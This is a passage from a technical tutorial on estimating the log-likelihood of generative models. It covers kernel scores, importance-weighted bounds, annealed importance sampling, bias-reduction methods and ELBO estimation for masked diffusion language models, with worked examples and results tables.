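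The log-likelihood depends strongly on σ. If the generator can reproduce an image exactly, halving σ raises the peak log-density by 784 log 2, or 543 nats, but it also quadruples the penalty for every mismatch.

Another problem is that stored pixels take only 256 values, so a density with narrow spikes at those values could score arbitrarily high. *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes the usual remedy, which is to add uniform noise as wide as the gap between adjacent pixel values. The average log density of the noisy images is then never greater than the log-probability that the model implies for the stored ones. Wu and colleagues also rescaled the pixels to lie between 0 and 1. This adds 784 log 256, or 4,347 nats, to every score, which is why their log-likelihoods are positive. On this scale, a model that spread its density evenly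 over all possible images would score zero.

These scores are averages per image. The thresholds of 5 to 10 nats for strong evidence apply to whole data sets, and a lead of 1 nat per image adds up to 10,000 nats over 10,000 test images. So it is usually clear which of two generators has the higher likelihood, unless the estimates are biased.

### Kernel scores

For several years, researchers scored GANs with a kernel density estimate, also known as a Parzen window. They typically generated 10,000 images and placed a bump on each, as with simulated response times. Density is much harder to estimate for images than for response times because images have so many more dimensions.

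With the best bandwidth, halving the error in a density takes about 2^((D+4)/2) times as many draws, where D is the number of dimensions. That is nearly six times as many for a response time (D = 1) and about a million times as many for a grey patch of 6 by 6 pixels (D = 36). Theis and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to patches of this size from a collection of small photographs, so they knew the exact log-likelihood. The kernel score stayed far below it even with a very large number of draws.

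An inaccurate score could still rank models correctly, but kernel scores don't. Theis and colleagues compared published scores for handwritten digits with two of their own:

| Source of the images | Kernel score (nats) |
|---|---|
| GAN | 225 |
| Real training images | 243 |
| Moment-matching network with an autoencoder | 282 |
| 10,000 cluster centres | 313 |

A deliberately poor model scored highest, above even the real images, which no model should beat because they are draws from the true distribution. To build it, Theis and colleagues sorted the training images into 10,000 clusters, averaged each cluster, and used the averages as generated images. This model can produce only 10,000 different pictures, and its actual log-likelihood on new images is minus infinity. It scores higher than the real images because averages lie closer to new images than real images do. Two random images from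 the same cluster are, on average, twice as far apart in squared distance as an image and the cluster's centre.

Wu and colleagues point out that if the bump has the same width as the assumed noise, a kernel score is the average of p(x | z) over draws of z from the prior. Its logarithm is therefore too low on average, and the shortfall is very large because hardly any draws from the prior produce an image close to the test image. The shortfall is larger for small σ, so researchers who choose σ by kernel score end up with too much noise.

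### Drawing from the encoder instead

A VAE's encoder offers a better place to look. For an image x, it gives a distribution q(z | x) over latent values, which serves as the proposal for importance sampling. Each draw from it gets the weight

w = p(x, z)/q(z | x),

and the average of k weights is an unbiased estimate of p(x). The average of its logarithm is the k-draw bound:

L_k = average of log[(w₁ + … + w_k)/k].

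With k = 1 this is the ELBO. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, proved that the bound never falls as k grows. For any m smaller than k, averaging k weights gives the same result as averaging each subset of m weights and then averaging those results. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so L_k is at least L_m. In the example from section 1, where an estimate is 0.1 or 0.3 with equal chance, a second draw raises the bound from L₁ = −1.753 to L₂ = −1.681, closer to the true value of −1.609. If the weights are bounded, L_k converges to the log-likelihood as k grows.

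Burda and colleagues used the bound for training as well as scoring. Their best model of black-and-white digits, trained with 50 draws per image, reached −82.90 nats, against −85.33 for a VAE of the same design trained with one draw. *Reinterpreting Importance-Weighted Autoencoders* (Cremer, Morris and Duvenaud, 2017) shows that the k-draw bound is also an ordinary ELBO, with q replaced by a more flexible distribution that the weights reshape towards the posterior.

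The estimate has little noise. The chance that it is more than b nats too high is at most e^(−b). Burda and colleagues deduce that if the bound is δ nats too low, single estimates have a mean absolute deviation of at most 2 + 2δ nats. The estimate can still be inaccurate, because δ can be large.

### How many draws importance sampling needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that the number of draws depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence

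D = average of log[p(z | x)/q(z | x)] over the posterior p(z | x).

An accurate estimate requires about e^D draws, and about that many are enough. At a typical latent value from the posterior, the posterior density is about e^D times the proposal's, so the proposal produces such values about once in e^D draws. With far fewer draws, the estimate almost always misses most of the likelihood.

For a latent value z drawn from the posterior, let W be the logarithm of its density ratio p(z | x)/q(z | x). With e^(D + t) draws, the average relative error in the likelihood is at most

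e^(−t/4) + 2√P(W > D + t/2).

The threshold is therefore sharp only on a logarithmic scale, and only if W does not vary much. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to find the tightest bound. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) replaces their two conditions with a single necessary and sufficient condition.

The law explains why draws from the prior fail. Suppose an image determines each latent variable to within a tenth of the prior's width. Each variable then adds about log 10 to D, so the estimate needs about 10¹⁰ draws with ten latent variables and about 10⁵⁰ with fifty.

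An encoder reduces D, but training it on the ELBO does not directly minimise the number of draws. The ELBO falls short of the log-likelihood by the divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over the encoder's distribution instead of the posterior. The two can disagree badly. Take 50 latent variables with a bell-shaped posterior, and an encoder that is centred correctly but has the wrong width:

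| Width of the encoder's distribution | Shortfall of the ELBO (nats) | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| Half the posterior's | 16 | about 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Twice the posterior's | 40 | about 8 million |

Training on the ELBO would favour a narrow encoder, which makes importance sampling impractical. Burda and colleagues found that training with more draws produced more spread-out encoder distributions. They scored every model with the k-draw bound at k = 5,000, so some of the advantage they measured from training with more draws could come from a tighter bound rather than a better decoder.

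The narrow encoder's weights also have infinite variance, yet the law still gives a finite number of draws. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that rare, very large weights dominate the variance, whereas the divergence averages the logarithm of the weights and so is much less sensitive to them. Even a finite variance can greatly overstate the number of draws needed. In an example from Chatterjee and Diaconis, the target is the number of heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, and the proposal uses a fair coin. The law gives about 3,700 draws and the variance gives 2.8 million. The logarithm of the weights has a standard deviation of 3.9 here, so the number actually needed could be about 50 times the law's figure.

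Researchers often check convergence by estimating the variance from the same draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this check is unreliable. When every draw misses the important region, all the weights are small, so the estimated variance is small too. They suggest instead accepting the result if the largest weight's share of the total is below, say, 1 percent on average.

They also give an example in which their own check fails. The proposal picks one of N points at random, while the target puts about half its probability on a single point and spreads the rest evenly. Until a draw hits that point, all the weights are equal and every check looks perfect, but the estimate is half the true value, which is an error of 0.69 nats in the log-likelihood with no visible noise.

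### Annealing from the prior to the posterior

Neal's annealed importance sampling (2001) avoids the exponential cost by moving from the prior to the posterior in many small steps. It uses a sequence of distributions proportional to

p(z) p(x | z)^β,

which is the prior when β = 0 and the posterior when β = 1. Each run, or chain, works as follows:

1. Draw z from the prior and set the weight w to 1.
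2. Raise β a little and multiply w by p(x | z) to the power of the increase.
3. Move z with a step of Markov chain Monte Carlo suited to the new distribution.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until β reaches 1.

The final weight is an unbiased estimate of p(x), even if the moves in step 3 explore poorly. Researchers average it over several chains. With no intermediate distributions, the method only averages over draws from the prior, as a kernel score does.

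If the moves explored perfectly, the variance of log w would be about V/T, where T is the number of steps and V is the variance of log p(x | z), averaged over β. In the example that needed 10⁵⁰ draws from the prior, V is about 4,950. With a single chain of 10,000 steps, log w would have a standard deviation of 0.7 nats and would fall short of the true log-likelihood by about 0.25 nats on average. Real chains explore less well, so their errors are larger.

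As with the k-draw bound, the logarithm of this unbiased estimate is too low on average, and it exceeds the true log-likelihood by more than 5 nats in fewer than 1 percent of runs.

In 2015, Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams introduced bidirectional Monte Carlo, a way to measure how far the estimate lies below the true value. They run the chain backwards, from the posterior to the prior, which gives an unbiased estimate of 1/p(x). The logarithm of this estimate is too low on average, so changing its sign gives an estimate of log p(x) that is too high on average. The true value lies between the averages of the forward and reverse estimates.

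A reverse run has to start with an exact draw from the posterior, which nobody has for a real image. For a simulated image, the latent values that produced it are such a draw. Researchers can therefore measure the gap on simulated images, but they have to assume the error is similar on real ones. That assumption is riskier for a poor generator because its images differ more from real ones.

### What annealing found in 2016

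Wu and colleagues compared GANs, VAEs and generative moment-matching networks (GMMNs), which learn to match the statistics of real images. They trained each type with 10 and with 50 latent variables. Every model had the same kind of pixel noise, with one fixed σ for all pixels and images.

They scored each image with 16 chains of 10,000 intermediate distributions. They also computed a kernel score from a million generated images and, for the VAEs, a k-draw bound from 200,000 draws. The three methods took about the same computing time. The table gives average log-likelihoods in nats for 1,000 test images, along with the gap between forward and reverse runs on simulated images:

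| Model | Annealing | k-draw bound | Kernel score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, 50 latent variables | 991.4 | 826.3 | 351.2 | 1.5 |
| GAN, 50 | 627.3 | – | 300.3 | 10.0 |
| GMMN, 50 | 593.5 | – | 277.2 | 1.1 |
| VAE, 10 | 705.4 | 486.5 | 408.7 | 0.8 |
| GAN, 10 | 328.8 | – | 259.7 | 0.9 |
| GMMN, 10 | 346.7 | – | 262.7 | 0.6 |

All three scores are lower bounds on average, so the highest is the most accurate. The kernel score is too low by at least 69 nats for the small GAN and 640 for the large VAE. Because the error is largest for the best model, the kernel score ranks the large VAE below the small one, although the large VAE's log-likelihood is 286 nats higher. The kernel score also reduces the difference between the two GMMNs from 247 nats to 14.

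The k-draw bound ranks the two VAEs correctly but is 165 and 219 nats too low. It was much closer on training images, where Wu and colleagues report a shortfall of at least 33 nats. They conclude that the encoder had overfitted, meaning it proposed good latent values for the training images but not for new ones. During training, the large VAE's k-draw bound on held-out images began to fall after 200 passes through the data, but the annealing estimate held steady. A researcher who relied on the bound would have blamed the decoder and stopped training too early.

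The bound does better on black-and-white digits, the version of the data that most VAE papers use. With 100,000 draws it gave −86.46 nats, compared with −85.62 for annealing. This 0.8-nat error still matters because published improvements on this data set are often only 1 or 2 nats. Starting the annealing chains from the encoder's distribution instead of the prior gave nearly the same result as ordinary annealing while using a tenth as many intermediate distributions.

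For most of the models, annealing was more precise than the experiment required. The choice of 1,000 test images by itself made the averages uncertain by 6 to 9 nats, so adding images would have helped more than lengthening the chains.

Wu and colleagues used the scores to test the common suspicion that GANs memorise their training images. If they do, they should score much higher on those images than on new ones, but the large GAN's training score was only 21 nats above its test score. The difference for the large VAE was 307 nats, so the VAE overfitted far more, though its score on new images was still the highest.

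The other suspicion was that GANs leave out parts of the data. Of 100 images from the large GAN, 37 were ones and only one was a two. This imbalance explains little of the GAN's low score. Making a digit ten times too rare lowers the log-likelihood of each image of that digit by at most log 10, or 2.3 nats, and the GAN was 364 nats behind the VAE.

The chains also produce latent values that approximately follow the posterior, so Wu and colleagues decoded them to see how closely each model could reproduce a given image. The VAEs reproduced nearly every image. The GANs and GMMNs failed on some, including some training images, and the small GAN turned some twos into other digits. The GANs and GMMNs seem unable to produce whole styles of handwriting, which is hard to notice from generated samples.

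The assumed noise explains some, but not most, of the difference between models. Choosing the best σ separately for each image raised the scores of the GANs and GMMNs by 39 to 91 nats. But a VAE with a more flexible noise model, which can learn that border pixels are almost always black, scored at least 2,200 nats. Changing the noise model therefore made a larger difference than changing the training method, and scores are comparable only between models with the same kind of noise.

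### Modern adversarial networks

GANs improved greatly after 2016, and Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, used annealing to test whether the GANs' likelihoods had improved too. They compared GANs with flow and diffusion models, whose log-likelihoods are easier to compute or bound. The table shows three models trained on small colour photographs. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The log-likelihood is in bits per colour value, and each image has 3,072 of these values.

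| Model | FID | Log-likelihood (bits per value) |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL, a GAN | 1.88 | −7.27 |
| DDPM++, a diffusion model | 2.92 | −2.99 |
| BigGAN-DiffAug, a GAN | 8.7 | −6.68 |

StyleGAN-XL has the best image statistics but the worst log-likelihood, only slightly better than the −8 bits per value that guessing each colour value at random would score. It scores 4.28 bits per value below the diffusion model, or about 9,100 nats per image.

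Friedman and Weiss used only 4 chains with 500 steps, a small fraction of the computation in Wu and colleagues' experiment. They chose 500 steps because the estimates for most test images changed little after that. This is weak evidence of accuracy, since kernel scores level off too, at values well below the true one. But even an error of a few hundred nats would not affect the comparison with the diffusion model. The ranking of the two GANs, which are about 1,300 nats apart, could change only if the error were much larger for one than for the other.

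The assumed noise is a more serious concern. The GANs had the same noise level for every pixel, a restriction the diffusion model did not have. Friedman and Weiss accept that this noise model may be too simple, but argue that it is still useful for comparing GANs with each other.

Friedman and Weiss also found evidence that doesn't depend on the comparison with other types of model. When they searched for the latent values that best reproduced a training image, StyleGAN-XL typically produced a realistic picture of something else, such as a different bird. A version trained only on herons gave photographs of house numbers a higher log-likelihood than new photographs of herons. That alone does not prove a fault, because simple images can have a high density under a good model. They therefore compared the training images with images each GAN had generated. For every GAN, the average log-likelihood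 of the training images was outside the range expected for its own images.

### Removing the remaining bias

If the draws are independent and their weights have a finite variance, the downward bias from taking the logarithm is roughly proportional to 1/M, where M is the number of draws. Several methods use this pattern to remove most or all of the bias.

The simplest is extrapolation. The researcher estimates the log-likelihood with several values of M, plots the results against 1/M, and extends the line to 1/M = 0. Doubling the draws halves the bias, so in the example with weights of 0.1 and 0.3, the limit should be 2L₂ − L₁, or −1.609. This is exactly right in the example, but usually a bias of order 1/M² remains.

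In *ML-PWS*, Reinhardt, Tkačik and ten Wolde (2026) used extrapolation to measure how much information 50 nerve cells in a salamander's retina transmit about a moving bar. They needed the log-probability of each recorded response, averaged over all the movements that could have caused it. Using a finite number M of simulated movements makes this log-probability too low and the information too high. The overestimate matters because their method is supposed to give a lower bound on the information. Their estimates fell on a straight line in 1/M, so they took the intercept as the corrected value. They also used the line to check that M was large enough for the extrapolation formula to hold.

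Extrapolation can add a lot of noise. If a researcher uses separate sets of M and 2M draws, the extrapolated value has nine times the variance of a plain estimate that uses all 3M draws. The researcher can avoid nearly all of this added noise by splitting one set of draws into halves, averaging the two log estimates, and subtracting that average from twice the log estimate for the full set. The random errors then largely cancel, and the variance stays about the same as for the full-set estimate.

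The jackknife applies the same idea by leaving out one draw at a time. If ℓ is the log estimate from all M draws and ℓ₋ is the average of the M estimates that each leave out one draw, the corrected value is

M ℓ − (M − 1) ℓ₋.

This also leaves a bias of order 1/M² and barely changes the variance when M is large. It takes little extra computation because the researcher can reuse the weights.

Random truncation can remove the bias completely. An estimator from 2020 called SUMO writes the log-likelihood as an endless sum,

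log p(x) = L₁ + (L₂ − L₁) + (L₃ − L₂) + …,

estimates the terms up to a random stopping point, and divides each by the probability of getting that far. Graded weights lack the cancellation that keeps the terms of IBS small.

The k-th difference is typically about s/k in size, where s is the standard deviation of a weight divided by p(x). If P_k is the probability of reaching it, the difference adds about s²/(k² P_k) to the variance and P_k to the expected number of draws. No choice of P_k makes both of these finite when summed over k. The estimator therefore has infinite variance or infinite average computing time, unless the researcher caps the number of draws and accepts a little bias.

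Multilevel Monte Carlo avoids this problem by doubling the number of draws at each level instead of adding one. At each level, the researcher compares the log estimate from all the draws with the average of the log estimates from the two halves. Most of the noise cancels, and the typical difference halves with each doubling. If the chance of reaching a level falls by a factor of about 2.8 from one level to the next, the estimate is unbiased, and both its variance and the average number of draws are finite.

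In *Convergence of Multi-Level Markov Chain Monte Carlo Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, Godichon-Baggioni, Lang and colleagues (2026) analysed a version for training, which estimates the gradient of the log-likelihood instead of its value. They cap the length of the Markov chain at T. The bias falls as 1/T while the average computation grows only as log T, but the upper bound they prove on the average squared size of the gradient estimate also grows as log T. The difference at each level compares the whole chain with its first half, so less noise cancels. In a test on small photographs, their method needed less computation than an existing bias-reduction method to reach the same log-likelihood. They measured log-likelihood using the k-draw bound with 1,000 draws, so the scores were still biased low.

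| Method | Remaining bias | Cost in variance |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation, separate draws | order 1/M² | nine times as high with two values of M |
| Extrapolation, reused draws | order 1/M² | almost none |
| Jackknife | order 1/M² | almost none |
| SUMO | none | infinite unless the average number of draws is infinite |
| Multilevel, comparing both halves | none | finite, but higher than for a plain average |
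| Multilevel gradients, capped at T | order 1/T | grows as log T |

None of these methods makes up for a bad proposal. If the draws miss the special point in Chatterjee and Diaconis's example, the estimates are equally wrong for every M, and extrapolation gives a flat line with an error of 0.69 nats. The unbiased methods are right on average only because rare runs do find the point. When the weights have infinite variance, as with the narrow encoder, the 1/M formula does not hold. Generators like these first need a better proposal or a longer annealing chain.

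### Whether likelihood measures the right thing

A generator's log-likelihood can be almost unrelated to the quality of its images. Theis and colleagues show this with two constructions. A program that stores the training images and adds imperceptible noise produces excellent pictures, but it gives new images a very low likelihood. In the other direction, they take a good model p and mix it with a model q that produces pure noise:

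0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x).

Ninety-nine percent of the images this mixture generates are worthless. Yet its likelihood for any image is at least a hundredth of the good model's, so its log-likelihood is lower by at most log 100, or 4.6 nats. For colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats, so a difference of 4.6 would go unnoticed. If q reproduces stored training images instead of noise, 99 percent of the mixture's output looks real, and its log-likelihood is still at most 4.6 nats below the good model's.

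Theis and colleagues reply that likelihood still measures something useful. Suppose someone uses the mixture to fill in the missing part of a photograph. Given the visible part, the probability that it came from the good model is

1/[1 + 99 q(x)/p(x)],

where x is now the visible part. A real photograph is vastly more probable under p than under q, so this is almost exactly one, and the mixture fills in the missing part as well as the good model would. The same applies to removing noise and to classifying images. Log-likelihood also determines how far a model can compress images without loss, since each nat of improvement saves 1.44 bits per image.

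The results for GANs fit this argument. Friedman and Weiss trained a separate GAN on each class of image and assigned each new image to the class whose GAN gave it the highest likelihood. Simply choosing the class of the most similar training image was more accurate, even though the GANs generated realistic pictures of every class.

Theis and colleagues conclude that the measure should match the use. If the purpose is to make pictures, it is appropriate for people to judge the images, although they can fail to notice that a generator copies its training data or leaves out part of it. Likelihood is better for compression or inference, if the estimate is accurate enough. To detect a loss of 4.6 nats, the estimate must be within a few nats per image. On Wu and colleagues' grey-scale digits, annealing was this accurate for five of the six models, judging by the simulated images, while the kernel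 scores and the k-draw bound were wrong by at least 69 nats for every model they tested.

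## Language models that generate by unmasking text

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it represents as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Most language models write from left to right, so the log-likelihood of a text with L tokens is a sum that needs no sampling:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1}).

For a text that already exists, the network can compute all the terms in a single forward pass, meaning one run of the network (Samuel and Charpentier, 2025, *Dual-Objective Language Models*).

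A masked diffusion model instead starts from a row of masks and fills in a few at a time, in no fixed order. Because each pass can produce several tokens, generation can be fast, and *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) reports speeds of thousands of tokens per second. But the likelihood is no longer easy to compute, because the same text can arise in many orders. The order is therefore a latent variable, and a text of 100 tokens has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders.

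### From orders to masks

Suppose the model fills in one token at a time and every order is equally likely. For a given order σ, the probability of the text is a product like the one for an ordinary model, with the tokens taken in the order σ. The likelihood is the average of these products, and Jensen's inequality gives

log p(x) = log[average of p(x | σ)] ≥ average of log p(x | σ).

The right-hand side is the ELBO. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Learned-Order Autoregressive Models* (2025) obtains the same average over orders by rearranging these models' training loss.

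Nobody has to simulate whole orders to estimate it. When l tokens are still hidden, every set of l positions is equally likely to be the hidden set, and each hidden token is equally likely to come next. The expected contribution of that step is therefore the average log-probability of the hidden tokens. Adding up the L steps gives

ELBO = average of (L/l) Σ log p(xᵢ | visible tokens),

where the sum runs over the hidden tokens, and the average is over all l from 1 to L and all ways of hiding l tokens. One draw takes one pass: choose l at random, hide l random tokens, add up the log-probabilities of the correct tokens, and multiply by L/l.

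Another method is to choose a masking rate t between 0 and 1, hide each token independently with probability t, and multiply the sum by 1/t. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* that the two methods have the same average, but hiding an exact number of tokens gives lower variance.

### A gap that more draws do not close

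An estimate of the ELBO differs from the log-likelihood because of Monte Carlo noise, which shrinks as the number of draws grows, and because of the gap between the ELBO itself and the log-likelihood, which more draws do not change.

Suppose a text of two tokens has probability 0.04 if the model fills in the first token first, and 0.01 if it starts with the second. If both orders are equally likely, the likelihood is the average of the two probabilities, 0.025, and its logarithm is −3.69. The ELBO is the average of the two logarithms, −3.91. Sampling more orders would only give a more precise estimate of −3.91.

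The gap is zero if every order gives the text the same probability. If the log-probabilities are roughly normally distributed across orders with standard deviation s, the gap is about s²/2, which is 0.5 nats for s = 1 and 12.5 nats for s = 5. Averaging the probabilities over several orders before taking the logarithm would narrow the gap, as the k-draw bound does for image generators, but each order takes one pass per token.

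Researchers disagree about how large the gap is in practice. *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2025) calls it negligible for a well-trained model. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) calls its size and variation across models "poorly understood".

### The noise in a text of 100 tokens

If a model gives each token in a 100-token text a loss of 2 nats (a log-probability of −2) regardless of which other tokens are visible, every unmasking order gives the same log-likelihood. The ELBO then equals the log-likelihood of −200 nats, and any error in the estimate comes from sampling.

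If each token is hidden independently with probability t, the number of hidden tokens K varies around 100t and the estimated loss is 2K/t. This averages 200 at every t, but its variance is 400(1 − t)/t. Averaging the variance over rates between a and 1 gives

400 × [log(1/a)/(1 − a) − 1],

which grows without limit as a approaches zero. The variance is therefore infinite if t can be arbitrarily close to zero. With a minimum rate of 0.001, the standard deviation is 49 nats. At that minimum, about nine masks in ten hide nothing and give an estimate of zero, while the rest give 2,000 nats or more. Averaging enough draws to reduce the standard deviation to 1 nat would take about 2,400 passes.

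Hiding exactly l tokens always gives (100/l) × 2l = 200 nats. Hiding tokens independently gives the same result if the researcher multiplies by 100/K instead of 1/t, where K is the number of tokens hidden. When t is uniformly random, every K from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so the two procedures are identical once the researcher discards masks that hide nothing.

Real tokens are not all equally hard to predict, and they get harder as more of the text is hidden. The table gives the standard deviation of a single draw in nats for three artificial texts, each with a total loss of about 200 nats:

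| Loss per token | Independent masking, rate at least 0.001 | Exact number hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Always 2 nats | 49 | 0 |
| 1 nat for half the tokens, 3 for the rest | 54 | 21 |
| Rises from 1 to 3 nats as more of the text is hidden | 67 | 58 |

In the last text, hiding an exact number of tokens helps little, because almost all the noise comes from how much of the text each draw hides. Using four masks that hide the same number of tokens would leave the standard deviation at 58 nats. Choosing the number independently for each mask would halve it to 29, and spacing the four numbers evenly would remove the noise, because the loss rises linearly with the number of hidden tokens.

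### Choosing the masking rates

Zhu and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If a researcher draws n_t masking rates and n_m masks at each, the variance of the estimated ELBO is

(variance between rates)/n_t + (average variance within a rate)/(n_t × n_m).

For a fixed number of passes, n_t × n_m, the second term is constant and the first is smallest with one mask per rate.

They tested this while training LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 350,000 pairs of responses in which one response was better. The training loss depends on a preference score made up of four ELBOs. For each response, the score uses the difference between its ELBO under the model in training and under a fixed reference model. The loss is a curved function of this score, so noise in the ELBOs also biases the loss. The table shows the variance of the score and the trained model's accuracy on GSM8K,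 a set of school mathematics problems:

| Masking rates | Masks per rate | Variance of the score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 44.0 | 80.1% |
| 1 | 4 | 7.3 | 81.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 4.7 | 82.3% |
| 4 | 1 | 2.2 | 82.8% |
| 8 | 1 | 1.0 | 83.3% |

With four passes per ELBO, using four rates instead of one cuts the variance by 70 percent without extra computation. The measurements seem imprecise, though, because four independent draws should reduce a variance of 44 to 11, not to 2.2. Eight passes make this stage of training take about eight times as much computation as one pass, but Zhu and colleagues put the total at less than 0.5 percent of the computation used in the model's original training.

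Using the same masks for both models has a much larger effect on the variance. With four passes, the variance was 2.2 when the model and its reference shared masks and 2,184 when they used separate ones. The same masks are easy or hard for both models, so most of the noise cancels in the difference. Shared masks take no extra passes, and a researcher comparing two masked diffusion models on the same text can use them too. The effect on accuracy was smaller and less consistent. Separate masks lowered the GSM8K score by 0.8 points but raised the scores on two of the eight other benchmarks.

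*Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Rojas, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces random rates with fixed ones. In tests on 1,000 texts from the web, the random rate caused most of the variance, and the loss rose smoothly with the rate, along a similar curve for many texts. The paper therefore uses Gaussian quadrature, which evaluates the curve at a few fixed rates and combines the results with fixed weights. With N rates, the method is exact if the curve is a polynomial of degree up to 2N − 1.

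Quadrature had lower variance and a smaller average error than the same number of random draws, and most of the improvement came with only two or three passes. Fixing the rates leaves a bias that more masks at the same rates cannot remove. If the curve is smooth enough, the squared bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/N⁴, where N is the number of rates, so it soon becomes negligible as N grows.

In contrast, Samuel and Charpentier found that accurate estimates of the ELBO needed at least 256 evenly spaced rates. They wanted to use these estimates to choose between answers to multiple-choice questions. Rojas and colleagues also cite a figure of up to 128 draws for reliable estimates with LLaDA.

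Part of the explanation may be that training can tolerate noise that would change which of two similar answers scores higher. Another possible reason is that Samuel and Charpentier's formula hides tokens independently and multiplies by 1/t. Spacing the rates evenly does not remove the resulting noise in the number of hidden tokens. In the text where every token has a loss of 2 nats, 256 evenly spaced rates still leave a standard deviation of about 3 nats, while a single draw with an exact number of hidden tokens has no error.

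Samuel and Charpentier used a pseudo-log-likelihood for their evaluations. The basic form hides one token at a time and adds up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens given all the others. This was more than ten times as fast as sampling the ELBO and more accurate in their tests, but it does not estimate the log-likelihood. If two rare words always appear together, each is certain given the other, so the pair adds zero to the total however improbable it is. Their version reduces this problem by also hiding some of the tokens after the one being scored.

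### Evaluating every block once

Many recent models divide the text into blocks, generate them from left to right, and use diffusion only within each block. An estimator for such a model must sample a block as well as a mask. Four random draws from four blocks miss at least one block 91 percent of the time.

*See Every Block Once* (He, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, November 2026) evaluates each block exactly once, with its own random masking rate. This removes the variance between blocks and leaves only the variance within them. On 1,000 responses from each of five data sets, the variance was 8 to 12 percent of the variance from four randomly chosen blocks. On the mathematics problems in GSM8K, matching this precision took about 32 random draws. The number of passes stays at four, but evaluating the blocks in parallel takes more memory as the number of blocks grows. Evaluating them one after another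 saves memory but takes longer.

Models trained with this estimator scored an average of 12.8 points higher on five benchmarks than models trained with randomly chosen blocks. Lower variance may not be the main reason, because in tests on two of the benchmarks, the variance of the gradient used to update the model fell by only 4 to 21 percent. He and colleagues suggest that the model also benefits from learning from every block at every step. Their estimator is unbiased for a training objective that stands in for the log-likelihood, so it does not reduce any gap between the two.

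Some block models can evaluate all their blocks in a single pass. *DUEL* (2026) describes an implementation that feeds the network the original text together with a partly hidden copy. With blocks of four tokens, one pass over this double-length input gives 256 draws, one for each block, while a model without blocks gets only one draw per pass.

### Comparing an exact value with a bound

Researchers usually report a language model's log-likelihood as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, but models can only be compared on the same text divided into the same tokens. For a masked diffusion model, the ELBO gives an upper bound on the perplexity.

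*Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) lists results on the One Billion Words benchmark, many of them taken from earlier papers. The last column, calculated from the perplexities, shows how much each model's loss exceeds that of the ordinary left-to-right model:

| Model | Perplexity | Extra loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right transformer | 22.83 (exact) | – |
| D3PM, an early diffusion model | 82.34 (bound) | 1.28 |
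| MDLM, with a simplified training loss | 31.78 (bound) | 0.33 |
| Block diffusion, 16 tokens per block | 30.60 (bound) | 0.29 |
| Block diffusion, 4 tokens per block | 28.23 (bound) | 0.21 |

If a diffusion model's perplexity bound were below 22.83, the diffusion model would have the higher likelihood, apart from sampling noise. A bound above 22.83 doesn't show which model has the higher likelihood, because the diffusion model's true perplexity could still be below 22.83. Some of the improvement from blocks of 16 to blocks of 4 could also come from a tighter bound rather than a better model, because smaller blocks allow fewer orders.

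Kuleshov and colleagues argue that the two kinds of model can be compared by perplexity if partly masked texts are treated as latent variables. They add that the comparison became meaningful once simpler training losses had removed most of the difference between them. But the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood matters more when that difference is small. The gap would have to be 1.28 nats per token to account for all of D3PM's disadvantage, but only 0.33 to account for all of MDLM's.

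The choice of estimator can change the reported loss by even more. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, evaluated the same set of diffusion models in four ways, using about 100 million tokens each time. The results differed by up to a nat per token. The table shows the loss they extrapolated for a model with unlimited size and training data:

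| Estimator | Extrapolated loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| One fixed masking rate of 0.5 | 1.91 |
| Nine fixed rates from 0.1 to 0.9 | 2.42 |
| One random rate per batch of texts | 2.66 |
| A random rate for each block of 64 tokens | 3.35 |

With so many tokens, noise is unlikely to explain these differences. The loss at a single masking rate is not a bound on anything, and if the loss curve bends upward, as Rojas and colleagues found, the loss at a rate of 0.5 is below the average over all rates. Madsen and colleagues describe the last two estimators as unbiased for the same bound, but the last one's formula averages over all the hidden tokens in a text, so blocks with more hidden tokens, which are harder to predict, get more weight. If the loss rises linearly from 1 to 3 nats as the masking rate increases, that formula gives 2.33 nats instead of the correct 2.

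All four estimators gave very similar results for how the best model size grows with the computing budget. Madsen and colleagues conclude that researchers can compare models evaluated with the same estimator, but cannot compare absolute losses from different estimators.

A modest error in the loss can look like a large difference in efficiency. Kuleshov and colleagues mention studies in which diffusion models needed 16 times as much computation as left-to-right models to reach the same perplexity. In Madsen and colleagues' fits with one random rate per batch, 16 times the computation lowers the loss by only about 14 percent. Under that scaling, a bound 16 percent above the true loss would make a model appear to need 16 times as much computation.

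*DUEL* avoids the bound by using a deterministic rule to choose the order in which the model fills in the text. At each step, the rule picks the next position using only the network's predictions from the visible tokens. Each text can then arise in only one order, so its log-likelihood can be computed exactly as a single sum, without sampling noise. This requires one network pass per step, or 100 passes for 100 tokens filled in one at a time. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap* uses this method with the rule that picks the position where the network is most confident, which it describes as the default for generating text with these models.

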